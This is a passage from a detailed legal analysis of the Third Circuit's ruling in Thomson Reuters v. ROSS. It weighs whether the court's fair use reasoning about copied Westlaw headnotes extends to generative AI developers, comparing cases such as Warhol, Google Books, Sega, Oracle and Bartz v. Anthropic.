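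It isn't clear that dividing the work between two companies, as in Kang's hypothetical, would make the copying lawful. A judge could find that the embeddings company made its product for a Westlaw competitor and shared that competitor's purpose. ROSS's arrangements resembled the hypothetical, since LegalEase sold it the memos. But ROSS did not contest its responsibility for LegalEase's copying, so the court never had to decide when one company's purpose counts as another's. This matters for generative AI because a developer may sell access to one model to thousands of businesses, of which one builds a legal research service and another a recipe app. If the developer's purpose includes everything its customers do with the model, almost any copyright owner could find a competitor among them. But if it includes none of those uses, companies could avoid the ruling by dividing the work as Kang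 describes.

Butler (2025), *2 Errors Limit The Potential Influence Of AI Fair Use Case*, predicted that courts would discount Bibas's decision because its treatment of intermediate copying discussed only the software cases and passed over those on plagiarism detection, search engines and Google's scanning of books. That prediction now needs revising, because the Third Circuit did look beyond software, considering Google's book scanning and distinguishing it. Critics can still argue that the court drew the wrong lesson from it.

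### Merger and the ownership of a legal rule

Dave Hansen argued in an October 2, 2026, article for Authors Alliance that the court had also got merger wrong and done fair use a disservice. In a caption, he hoped that only three judges would end up "getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong".

Under the merger doctrine, nobody can own an idea by copyrighting the few ways to word it. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a federal appeals court refused to protect a sweepstakes entry rule because it could be worded in so few ways that someone might copyright them all and leave no wording for anyone else.

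The invented headnote about the tenant reads, "A tenant who stays on after the lease ends, and whose rent the landlord accepts, becomes a month-to-month tenant." A rival editor might write, "If a landlord accepts rent from a tenant who has stayed past the end of the lease, the tenancy becomes month to month." This version reorders the clauses, but there isn't much else to change, because an accurate version has to mention the expired lease, the rent and the monthly tenancy, and lawyers have settled terms for these things. Westlaw's drafting guidelines restrict its editors further.

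Several of ROSS's supporters had pressed this point or one close to it. Legal technology companies devoted a section of the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) to arguing that merger prevents anyone from owning an individual headnote. Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit that publishes court records, joined a brief that described headnotes as short, factual summaries of legal rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with library associations and the Internet Archive. They argued as a fallback that any copyright in the headnotes was "extraordinarily thin" (quoted in Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*), which would mean it covered little more than near-exact copying. This argument would probably not have saved ROSS, because Bibas had already set aside every headnote that the memo questions did not follow very closely.

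The court's finding on originality also answers the merger question, because if editors have so much to decide before they settle on a wording, an opinion can give rise to many different headnotes. Thomson Reuters also stressed that the Supreme Court has repeatedly recognized copyright in headnotes, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The Court did so as early as *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), a dispute over volumes of Illinois court reports.

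Whether the answer succeeds depends on what counts as the idea. Editors can express the idea of "what matters in this opinion" in a great many ways, but they can express the rule about tenants in very few. The Second Circuit faced the same problem in *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991), which concerned a newspaper form that listed nine statistics about baseball pitchers. It took the broader view of the idea and allowed the copyright, reasoning that protecting a selection based on taste and opinion posed little danger to the underlying idea. An editor's choice of legal issues also involves some taste, but once the editor has chosen the rule about tenants, there are still only a few ways to state it.

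So Hansen's objection has force, though more for some headnotes than others. Westlaw's guidelines, which Montgomery-Reeves quoted, allow a headnote to state the law in the abstract or to give the result that the law requires on the facts of the case. An editor has little freedom in stating a bare rule, but more in writing a headnote about a florist who kept paying rent while negotiating a new lease, because the editor has to decide whether to mention the florist and the negotiations. Merger ought to succeed against some of the 2,243 headnotes and fail against others, but outsiders can't count how many because the real headnotes remain under seal.

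If ROSS had won on merger, the Third Circuit would not have had to address the argument about AI, because ROSS needs no fair use defence for copying sentences that copyright doesn't protect. But the judges spent much of the June hearing on fair use, which Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, took as a possible sign that the court would not decide the case on the narrower ground of merger.

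Merger matters less to companies that train large models than the dispute over headnotes might suggest, because these companies copy whole documents. Their training sets are full of factual text, and no one can own the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level". But a newspaper report of a flood contains both facts that anyone may repeat and a reporter's decisions about which witness to quote, what to explain and where to begin. Thousands of reporters could write that story differently, so merger would almost never excuse copying the whole article. It could excuse copying from collections of very short entries, such as product specifications, catalogue descriptions and one-line summaries of scientific findings. Developers often want such material for the later stages of training, when they need clean examples of questions and answers. TechSpot drew attention to companies that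 work with editorial material built on public records, and these companies have the most to lose from the court's view of headnotes.

### The appeal to national security

ROSS also gave the court a reason, unrelated to the wording of headnotes, to favor AI training. On March 12, 2026, it sent a letter on fair use and national security that cited Anthropic filings docketed three days earlier. Bloomberg Law reported that ROSS also relied on "recent public events".

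ROSS separately pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Thomson Reuters had the stronger argument. Judges can give weight to the government's views, but they decide for themselves what the Copyright Act means, and a general position on AI doesn't establish whether a legal search engine served the same purpose as Westlaw.

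The argument about security is also incomplete. Models need data, but it doesn't follow that developers need to take it without paying. A federal statute already makes some provision for urgent government work. When a contractor infringes a copyright while acting for the government with its consent, the owner can claim compensation from the United States but can't sue the contractor or stop the work. The statute may not cover a model that a company trained for the general public and later sold to the Pentagon. A developer in that position would have a stronger argument than ROSS, which had closed its search engine five years before it wrote to the judges about national security.

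Now that ROSS has lost, such a developer would also have to persuade judges that ROSS's engine was a special case, despite what the company told the court. ROSS and its allies described the appeal as a contest over AI training in general, and ROSS's lawyer said that the engine used the same fundamental technology as any AI model. Judges don't have to hold one company's rhetoric against another, and the Third Circuit never adopted ROSS's description of the stakes. But a copyright owner suing over a chatbot can quote ROSS's lawyer to argue that the chatbot and the engine are fundamentally similar.

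## The case that the reasoning reaches generative AI developers

Copyright owners took the ruling as a warning to the AI companies they are suing. Nine days after the decision, Kevin Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, a group that lobbies for copyright owners, from film studios and record labels to individual writers and photographers. The group had already sided with Thomson Reuters by filing a brief in the appeal (Copyright Alliance, 2025). On October 29, 2026, it filed a brief against OpenAI, citing the new ruling to argue that AI training has no transformative purpose (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

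The opinion's wording gives this reading some support. Montgomery-Reeves explained the fair use result in a single clause, writing that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose". A company can compete with a publisher and share its purpose whether its software retrieves existing text or writes new text.

Some of ROSS's supporters also doubt that the distinction between generative and non-generative AI matters much. When Bibas stressed in 2025 that the case before him was not about generative AI, Sag called the distinction "murky". Sag thinks ROSS should have won, so he and the Alliance want opposite results. But if a search engine and a chatbot are alike in the ways that matter, their developers should get the same result, and the first appeals court to decide has ruled against ROSS.

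### The argument from the easier case

The main argument for the broad reading is that generative AI developers' copying is harder to defend than ROSS's in every respect, so it must be unfair if ROSS's was. ROSS lost even though its customers never saw a headnote, the headnotes were largely factual, and the 2,243 at issue made up about 0.008% of Westlaw's collection. Developers of large language models copy whole novels and articles in enormous numbers, and their systems sometimes reproduce passages from them.

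Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". It works only if the second case is at least as bad on every point that decided the first. Suppose a court fines a driver for parking at the entrance to an emergency room for ten minutes. That doesn't show that a driver who leaves a car in an empty field all day should be fined too, even though the second driver parked for much longer, because the court fined the first driver for where the car was parked.

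### Copies that customers never see

The comparison holds up well for hidden copies, because the court gave very little weight to the fact that users never saw ROSS's. Brinsa advised AI companies to read this part of the opinion twice, because putting a model between the copy and the product "did not change the question". A language model developer who argues in a Delaware court that users never see the training books would be repeating an argument that failed for ROSS.

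The developer may also be unable to say it truthfully. Models memorize some of their training text and can repeat it. Sag wrote in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the memorized share is clearly very small, but that 0.001% of trillions of tokens, the text fragments a model processes, "is still a big number". For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that percentage, which is illustrative rather than measured, would come to 100 million tokens, or roughly the text of 750 novels.

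Sag answers that memorized text matters little for fair use unless a model reproduces it in ordinary use. A researcher may extract a paragraph with hundreds of carefully designed prompts, but few customers use a chatbot that way. This limit is reasonable, and an earlier case supports it. In 2015, the Second Circuit approved Google's book search partly because its restrictions kept users from piecing short snippets together into a usable copy of a book. A developer who blocks long verbatim passages can make a similar argument.

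Such a developer would be in about the same position as ROSS, whose product displayed no headnotes. The developer would still have to show that its product served a different purpose, which ROSS failed to do. And if the filter fails and the chatbot prints most of a chapter, the publisher can sue over that output even if the training was fair use.

### Creative works and the second factor

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored ROSS because headnotes involve little creativity. Novels are more creative, so a developer who trained on them should expect to lose on this factor.

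Many works, such as newspaper reports, fall between headnotes and novels. Computer code is functional, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court placed the code at issue further from the core of copyright than most programs. A large training set contains all of these, so the factor could favor a developer against one plaintiff and count against it with another in the same lawsuit. In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court also gave weight to the fact that Ford's memoirs were unpublished, which suggests that a developer who trains on leaked manuscripts is worse off than one who trains on published books.

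Developers often want well-written books because the writing is good. This weakens the reply that a source's creativity doesn't matter, which developers can base on the fact that a model learns grammar, facts and patterns of language that nobody owns. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a suit by authors in California, Judge William Alsup accepted for purposes of his ruling that Anthropic had chosen their books for their expressive qualities, and he counted the second fair use factor against the company.

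Alsup still held that the training was fair. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also found that the second factor favored the authors but ruled for Meta on training. The Copyright Alliance argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on either decision, but both are examples of how seldom this factor changes a result. The trial ruling against ROSS is another, since ROSS won this factor and still lost, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) noted. Losing the factor therefore probably won't hurt OpenAI much.

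Developers who copy creative works have a weaker argument than ROSS did on whether copyright protects the material, a question that comes before fair use. ROSS could argue both that the headnotes were unprotected and that its use of them was fair. No developer can seriously argue that a novel is unoriginal, or that its plot could be told in only a few ways, so a developer who copied one depends much more heavily on fair use.

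### Whole works in great numbers

The claim that ROSS took only a small amount is the weakest part of the comparison, because the Third Circuit counted each headnote as a complete work. On that view, ROSS took thousands of whole works. A copyright owner who uses the court's reasoning against OpenAI can't also describe ROSS's copying as small.

The owner can still argue that developers take whole works, as ROSS did, and take many more of them. But under the Copyright Act, the third fair use factor compares the portion taken with "the copyrighted work as a whole", so a novelist's position on that factor is the same whether the developer copied one other book or five million. The number of works matters far more to the damages a losing developer would owe. Statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss, normally start at $750 for each registered work, so a million works would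 mean at least $750 million.

The scale of training may even help the developer explain its purpose. ROSS trained on about 25,000 memos, and the headnotes behind them shaped much of what its program learned. By contrast, Sag calls the influence of any single item on a language model "typically microscopic".

An author can respond that if one book makes almost no difference to the model, the developer didn't need it, and the Third Circuit held it against ROSS that it took more than it needed. But the same reasoning would apply to every other author's book, and a developer who left out every work it could individually spare would have nothing to train on. Sag had identified the underlying difficulty in Bibas's 2025 ruling, noting that whether copying is "necessary" depends on how generally one frames the question. ROSS, for example, could have built a legal search engine without headnotes,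 but perhaps not on its budget.

The Third Circuit seems to have considered the headnotes as a group, since it compared them with ten million free opinions rather than checking whether ROSS could have done without each one. A judge who took the same approach to a chatbot would compare all the copyrighted text in the training set with all the text that was free to use. That would be much better for the developer than having to justify its use of each book, although it would still have to prove that the free text would not have been enough.

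### How developers got their copies

Several generative AI developers may look worse than ROSS in how they obtained their material. LegalEase had access to Westlaw, though people connected with ROSS also tried to get access by deception. Meta and Anthropic downloaded books from shadow libraries, online collections of pirated works. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

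The ROSS opinion adds little to that argument, because the court left open whether good faith matters. Sag's approach may be more useful to a judge. He considers piracy under the fourth factor, asking whether the developer avoided paying in a real market for lawful copies. Publishers generally weren't selling digital collections for training at the time, he writes, so the answer depends on whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative. Anthropic later did this, so it is hard for a company of similar means to say that it was impossible.

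### Whether new output makes the use transformative

Developers can answer the whole comparison by arguing that a chatbot produces something new. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which formally supports neither side, Sag argues that training is highly transformative and proposes in one heading that courts measure transformativeness "by outputs under realistic conditions". In his account of the brief, he writes that a model's output typically looks nothing like any of the works it was trained on.

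ROSS's output also differed from the headnotes it copied, since every answer was a quotation from a judicial opinion. The Third Circuit still found the use barely transformative because ROSS's product served the same purpose as Westlaw. Under that approach, new text helps a developer only if it shows that the product serves a different purpose.

The ability to write sometimes gives a generative model a different purpose from the works it was trained on. A novelist whose book helped teach a model to fix spreadsheets would struggle to name a purpose that the two share. But the ability to write can also bring a product closer to the original. ROSS's search engine could not produce headnotes, so its customers could replace only the service surrounding Westlaw's headnotes and had to read the judges' passages for themselves. A chatbot can read an opinion and write a serviceable headnote in seconds,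 which a law firm might use in place of Westlaw's. On these facts, a generative legal tool would be a more direct substitute than ROSS was.

The claim against ROSS concerned copies made during training, and the developer made such copies too. The developer could defend a new headnote on the ground that Westlaw doesn't own the idea of summarizing opinions and anyone may write a competing headnote, but that defense doesn't excuse the training copies.

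Sag accepts that a developer could weaken the incentive to produce a source by using information extracted from it to build a direct substitute, and that a court could count this under the fourth factor. His position therefore leaves room for a result like the one in ROSS, even though he considers it almost too obvious to state that training is transformative. He and the Alliance disagree about how many generative products are such substitutes.

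### A narrow holding and a method that travels

The argument that generative AI developers should lose because ROSS lost an easier case also breaks down over competition. Developers copy more creative material than ROSS did, and their systems sometimes reveal it, so ROSS's case was easier to defend in those respects. But ROSS lost mainly because it was trying to replace Westlaw, and a general chatbot may have no comparable target, so ROSS's case was harder to defend on the factor that counted most. The comparison takes away some defenses that developers would like to use, but it doesn't show that they must lose.

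Brinsa takes a middle view that fits the opinion better, considering the holding narrow but expecting courts to borrow its method. Brinsa writes that the Third Circuit "declined to treat training as a sealed technical step". Sarah Speight similarly writes in World IP Review that the ruling's framing of fair use "may be recycled" in other disputes.

The court's approach was visible before the ruling. According to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*, the judges spent the June hearing on familiar copyright questions, such as what ROSS had copied, why it used the material and whether its product competed with the original. MLex reported that Thomson Reuters's lawyer urged them to focus on purpose instead of the technology. The judges' questions can also be asked about products other than search engines.

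Suppose a library licenses background music for advertisements, and a start-up trains a music generator on its recordings without permission. If the start-up sells the generator to advertising agencies, the court's reasoning leads to much the same result as in ROSS. The generator gives agencies the same thing the library does, background music. The agencies never hear the library's recordings, but a similar fact did little to help ROSS. The start-up could have commissioned musicians instead, and saving money does little to justify copying. Agencies that buy the generator will cancel their subscriptions to the library.

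Now suppose the start-up sells the generator only to hospitals, where it composes sounds that follow a patient's heartbeat. The copying during training is the same, but the product does something that no recording in the library can do, and the library loses no customers. A judge using the Third Circuit's method could find this use fair. It is hard to explain why the two cases should come out differently under the broad reading, or why the advertising version should lose if the ruling is confined to search engines.

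In its brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance argues that earlier fair use decisions may be instructive but do not dictate the outcome, even in cases with similar facts or technology. The Alliance is trying to stop OpenAI from relying on cases such as the one over Google's book search. The argument also favors the middle view, because OpenAI can say the same about ROSS.

Copyright lawyers had expected an early test, and it came within a month in the OpenAI litigation. Outsiders had filed 52 briefs by October 30 (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). Of these, 26 supported the authors and news publishers, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. Publishing groups, including the Association of American Publishers, objected that a broad view of fair use transfers value to "industries that neither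 incurred the costs nor assumed the risks" of producing the works. ROSS fits that description closely, because it used the headnotes to avoid the expense of writing its own questions. Language model developers fit it less well, because they also spend heavily and take risks, though on computers and engineers.

PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) lists a group of AI start-ups and a group of copyright law professors among the plaintiffs' supporters, so the sides aren't simply creators against technology companies. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, two of the professors who had argued on ROSS's side, supported neither party this time. Sag also supported neither party, explaining that the judge would have to decide some issues on the evidence and might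 decide them against OpenAI.

| Fact about ROSS | Effect on a generative AI defendant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers never saw the headnotes | Hurts | The court gave hidden copying little weight, and a chatbot may reveal some of what it copied |
| The headnotes were published and largely factual | Hurts slightly | Novels and songs get stronger protection, though the second factor seldom decides a case |
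| ROSS copied whole headnotes | Hurts | Developers also copy whole works and must show that their purpose required it |
| ROSS could have used free judicial opinions | Helps | A developer may be able to prove that free text could not do the same job |
| ROSS set out to replace Westlaw | Helps a general chatbot | The chatbot may have no single rival, but a product sold as a replacement for its source loses this advantage |
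| ROSS's system wrote nothing new | Could help or hurt | New text may show a different purpose, or it may replace the original more directly |

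## Whether training has a purpose of its own

Whether the ROSS ruling applies to a company like OpenAI depends first on how a judge describes the purpose of training. Judge Bibas changed his view of ROSS's purpose between his 2023 and 2025 opinions, though the product hadn't changed. In 2023 he thought that ROSS might have created a "brand-new research platform" with a different purpose from Westlaw's, as quoted by Sookman. By 2025 he had decided that ROSS used the headnotes "to create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

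The Third Circuit accepted the later description because ROSS had trained its program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", a phrase TechSpot quoted from Montgomery-Reeves.

### How broadly to describe a purpose

ROSS copied headnotes to produce numbers, which it used to train a ranking program. It built the program to help lawyers find the law, so that they would pay for a subscription. All of these were ROSS's purposes, and whether it shared a purpose with Westlaw depends on which one a judge considers. Producing numbers has nothing in common with a lawyer's purpose in reading a headnote, but helping lawyers find the law is also Westlaw's purpose.

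Neither the goal of making money nor the technical step works as a legal test of purpose. Nearly every company copies to make money, so the first description would make almost all commercial copying look alike. The second would too easily make a copy's purpose look different from the original's. Someone who photocopies a textbook to avoid buying it could say that the purpose was to put toner on paper, which the textbook's author never set out to do.

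ROSS's supporters, including Authors Alliance (2025), wanted the purpose of training described in terms close to the technical step. At the June hearing, according to Stevens & Lee, Judge Bove asked why ROSS's tool was transformative rather than "just a different type of legal search engine". ROSS's lawyer answered that the company had taught a machine to think like a lawyer. The law firm Sterne Kessler reported that one judge was frustrated with him for "dancing" around the question.

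His answer described how the engine worked, but Bove had asked what it was for. Software companies can almost always point to a technical step that the original's author never performed, so if such steps were enough, the companies would rarely lose on the first factor. But judging training by the finished product also creates a problem. A developer might train a model for research in January and decide in June to sell it to law firms. It isn't obvious that the June decision should change the purpose of copying done in January. This problem didn't arise in ROSS's case because ROSS meant to compete with Westlaw from the start.

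### *Warhol* and the particular use

The main authority on shared purpose is *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid $400 for a licence to use Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince as the reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and then 15 more works from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher put one of those 15 works on the cover of a commemorative issue, paying Warhol's foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing.

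The foundation said that Warhol's picture commented on celebrity, which Goldsmith's photograph did not. The Supreme Court looked instead at the use Goldsmith complained about, licensing a portrait of Prince to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Photographers license their portraits for the same purpose. The Court left open whether hanging the same picture in a museum would be fair.

Kang reads *Warhol* as support for ROSS because the Supreme Court examined a specific use rather than competition in the abstract, and Kang takes ROSS's specific use to be turning text into numbers for a machine. This reading has some support, since Thomson Reuters sued only over copies made while building the engine. But the Supreme Court asked what the magazine wanted the portrait for. It didn't treat silkscreen printing as a purpose, although Warhol's technique was very different from Goldsmith's.

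The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief against OpenAI that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older fair use decisions OpenAI relies on. That is plausible for decisions that treated any new character as enough, but less so for decisions that found a different purpose, which *Warhol* still allows.

In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court could consider the picture's use on a magazine cover separately from its display in a museum, because the foundation used the picture at different times for different customers. A general chatbot's uses are harder to separate. When a developer copies a novel into its training data, the same copies contribute to a model that helps a student with chemistry, a programmer with a bug and a parent who wants a bedtime story. A judge could look at what most customers do with the chatbot, or could decide that one competing use is enough to count against the developer.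 The Third Circuit had no reason to choose, because ROSS sold a single service.

### Google Books and the purpose of search

Google scanned more than 20 million library books, many still under copyright, so that people could search their full text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit held that this was fair use. The search results served a different purpose from reading the books, since they gave people information about them, such as which ones mention a particular battle.

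As Brinsa noted, the Third Circuit distinguished the Google Books case from ROSS's because ROSS's tool sent nobody to Westlaw. A simpler difference is that lawyers use headnotes to find cases, so ROSS copied a search aid, while Google copied books such as novels. If Google had instead copied a rival's annotated library catalogue to build its own, both catalogues would have helped people search, and the case would have been close to ROSS's.

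*Authors Guild* should therefore help a developer who trained on novels more than it helped ROSS. Its help is still limited because a chatbot can provide the substance of a book as well as information about it. Someone who asks Google Books about pruning roses gets a list of gardening books, but a chatbot gives instructions, so the user may never need a book. Copyright does not protect a method of pruning, however, and Authors Alliance argues that extracting facts and ideas from a work is highly transformative.

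The Copyright Alliance's brief also cites *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), in which the Second Circuit refused to extend the Google decision to a service that recorded television broadcasts. TVEyes let clients search the recordings and watch clips of up to ten minutes, and the court held that supplying the clips was not fair use. A chatbot that explains pruning in its own words gives the user more than Google's search results did, but it doesn't supply the author's expression as TVEyes did.

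### *Sega*, *Oracle* and copying in order to compete

ROSS's best precedents on hidden copying came from software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, but it didn't know what a game's code had to contain for the console to run it. Sega's games contained this information in object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes but people can't read. Accolade copied the code, converted it into a readable form, worked out the console's requirements and wrote its own games. Although those games competed with Sega's, the Ninth Circuit found the copying fair because Accolade had no other way to reach the parts of the code that copyright doesn't protect.

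*Sega*, like *Connectix*, lets a company copy a competitor's work to make a competing product if the copying is necessary. At the hearing, the judges said ROSS had no such need, since its employees could read the public opinions. According to Sterne Kessler, ROSS replied that the law requires only a legitimate purpose, not strict necessity, and mentioned the time pressure on a start-up. One judge said this "sounds very commercial".

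That exchange helps explain why the opinion contrasts copying that is necessary with copying that only makes a task easier. Accolade had to copy to make games that ran on the console, while ROSS could have made much the same search engine without copying headnotes, though later and at greater expense.

*Google v. Oracle* makes the contrast less clear. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, when it built the Android system for phones. Programmers used these lines as labels to call up ready-made tasks. Google could have invented new labels, but programmers already knew the old ones and would have had to learn the replacements. Google's reason for copying was therefore ease in the ordinary sense, for programmers as well as itself. The Supreme Court found the copying fair. Two years later, in *Warhol*, it said that copying may be justified when it is "reasonably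 necessary" to achieve a new purpose.

That standard is less strict than requiring that there be no alternative. ROSS therefore had some support for its claim that copying need not be strictly necessary, but it still needed a new purpose for the copying.

*Oracle* also bears on how broadly to describe a purpose. The Supreme Court acknowledged that Google used the labels partly for the reason Java's creator had written them. It said judges must examine "more specifically described" purposes, because a very general description would defeat nearly every claim that copying a program was fair. ROSS's supporters can fairly cite this against the Third Circuit. But the more specific purpose the Court found was a new platform for smartphones, which describes the product, not an engineering step inside Google. *Oracle* therefore offers much more support for being precise about what a product does than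 for ignoring the product.

### Whether a language model developer can show necessity

Kang compares training text to the code in *Sega*, arguing that text is a kind of functional code for machine learning. The comparison suits a language model better than it suited ROSS. Although anyone can read a novel, no one can read a billion pages and record how often each word follows another. A developer can argue that it must copy text into a computer to learn those patterns, which nobody owns, just as Accolade had to copy Sega's games to learn the console's requirements.

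This shows that the developer needs to copy some text, but not that it needs to copy without permission. In written evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that it would be impossible to train the leading models of the day without copyrighted materials. That may well be true, but it doesn't show a need to copy without permission, because copyrighted material includes text, such as Wikipedia, whose owners allow the use on certain conditions.

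In June 2025, researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models performed about as well as the same-sized models from Meta's first two Llama generations, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. This is evidence against the claim that no useful model could exist without unlicensed copying. It doesn't show that such text is enough for a leading model in 2026, which is far more capable than a small Llama from 2023.

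Developers can also buy licences, but an available licence doesn't necessarily defeat a claim of necessity. Accolade considered a licence from Sega and decided against it because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games, yet the Ninth Circuit still treated Accolade's copying as necessary. But only Sega's code contained the requirements of Sega's console. A developer looking for good modern prose can go to hundreds of publishers, and if one refuses or asks too much, another may agree.

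Whether copying is necessary also depends on what the developer is trying to build. A tool for sorting invoices requires only some invoices, but a company building an assistant for every subject can say that it needs text on every subject. The more ambitious the product, the easier it is to call the copying necessary. ROSS would then have had a stronger argument if it had planned a more ambitious product, which is an odd result for a test meant to limit copying.

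A judge could reduce that problem by asking what the developer tried first. Developers regularly train small models on different collections of text to see which works best. A developer could train two models of the same size, one only on free and licensed text and the other on that text plus the disputed works, and compare their performance. The developer would have real evidence of need if the first model were much worse at medicine or recent history. If it were slightly worse at everything, a publisher would say the test showed only that copying was convenient.

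The developer probably has the best chance when defending its use of a broad range of modern writing, and the worst when defending its use of a specialist collection, such as headnotes, whose contents someone could rewrite from public sources.

### The building standards ruling

A few months earlier, in the dispute between ASTM and UpCodes, the Third Circuit had described purpose in a way that helped the copier. The International Building Code incorporates some standards that ASTM sells, and Philadelphia and other places have adopted that code as law. UpCodes, a for-profit company, posted the full text of these standards on its website, free to read, and sold subscriptions with extra features. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the court held that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, finding that three factors favored it and that the fourth, the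 effect on the market, was equivocal.

On the surface, UpCodes had a weaker case than ROSS. It copied entire standards word for word and showed them to everyone, while ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. A builder could also read the same page on UpCodes as in the copy ASTM sells, so the purpose of both could be described as telling builders what the standard requires.

The court drew a finer distinction between ASTM, which publishes standards to guide an industry, and UpCodes, which publishes "only what the law is", according to the opinion as quoted by Sterne Kessler. UpCodes's site fit that description. It posted only versions that governments had adopted, usually not the latest ones, and arranged them by jurisdiction with local amendments, according to the law firm Reed Smith. An engineer who wants current best practice would still need to go to ASTM. The judges also pointed to a 2023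 decision in which the appeals court in Washington ruled for another copier of ASTM's standards, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported.

Both sides in the ROSS appeal said the UpCodes decision helped them, and an article carried by Xira noted how differently they read it. ROSS could argue that the court had accepted a commercial company's verbatim copying because its purpose was distinct. Thomson Reuters could answer that UpCodes needed the exact wording of the law, while ROSS could have written its own questions without making its answers less accurate.

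Thomson Reuters had the better argument. Together, the two rulings suggest that the Third Circuit cares less about whether people see the copies than about whether the copier needs those particular words for a purpose the original doesn't serve.

The comparison is limited because the UpCodes ruling came on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the case continues, so the court decided only who was likely to win. ASTM had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, while Thomson Reuters could point to law firms that had switched. A developer can still cite the ruling to show that selling subscriptions and copying whole works don't rule out fair use in the Third Circuit. The ruling would be less useful for defending a training set, because no law requires anyone to consult a particular novel.

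### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The best-known decision in a developer's favor described training more favorably. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over books it had used to develop its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It kept the pirated copies and the scans in a permanent digital library, from which it chose books for training.

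On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup ruled separately on the different uses of these books. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". In his view, Anthropic's models learned from books to produce something different, much as an aspiring writer learns by reading. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would be different if Claude had done so. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not shared the digital copies outside the company.

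Alsup ruled differently on the pirated library. Anthropic argued that fair use should also cover downloading the books, because the ultimate purpose was training. Alsup disagreed, because Anthropic kept the files as a general library even after deciding not to train on some of them. He held that building the library this way was not fair use, and doubted that any company could show that pirating books it could have bought was reasonably necessary.

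The two sides had switched positions. Thomson Reuters wanted judges to consider the copying in light of the product it served, while Anthropic wanted Alsup to consider the downloads in light of the training they served. Judge Chhabria did so in the Meta case that same week. The Copyright Alliance's brief also cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an oil company described its purpose as research after one of its scientists photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit described the purpose more narrowly, as getting articles for the scientist's files, which is why people buy journals. A narrow description can therefore hurt the copier, so judges can't assume it favors technology companies.

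Alsup's view of training may be easier to reconcile with the Third Circuit's than it first appears, because he relied on what the models produced as well as on the technical step. A general chatbot that writes new text and doesn't substitute for the authors' books could have a different purpose from those books under either approach. The two approaches would differ on a developer who trained a model to do the same job as the works it learned from. Alsup's comparison with human readers seems to excuse that developer, because writers learn from novels and then sell their own. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the shared purpose would probably weigh against the developer.

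The authors' remaining claim, over the pirated library, never went to trial. In July 2025, Alsup allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners, which exposed Anthropic to damages on hundreds of thousands of books. Statutory damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

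The sum is a misleading benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, though Mills calls it one. Alsup had already held the training fair, and Anthropic was facing trial over how it got the books, so the figure better reflects the price of piracy. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's finding on training, which leaves it as one trial judge's opinion.

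### Three products under two descriptions

Suppose three developers train generative models without permission. One uses headnotes to build a chatbot for lawyers, another uses novels to help build a general chatbot, and a third uses commercial recordings to build a song generator for listeners. None of the products reproduces a passage or melody from its training data.

| Product | Broad description | Narrow description | Likely result on purpose under the court's test |
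|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chatbot trained on headnotes | Helping lawyers find and understand the law, as headnotes do | Teaching software to compose answers to legal questions | Favors the copyright owner |
| General chatbot trained on novels | Giving people something to read, as novels do | Teaching software how language works | Favors the developer, unless it sells the chatbot as a source of fiction |
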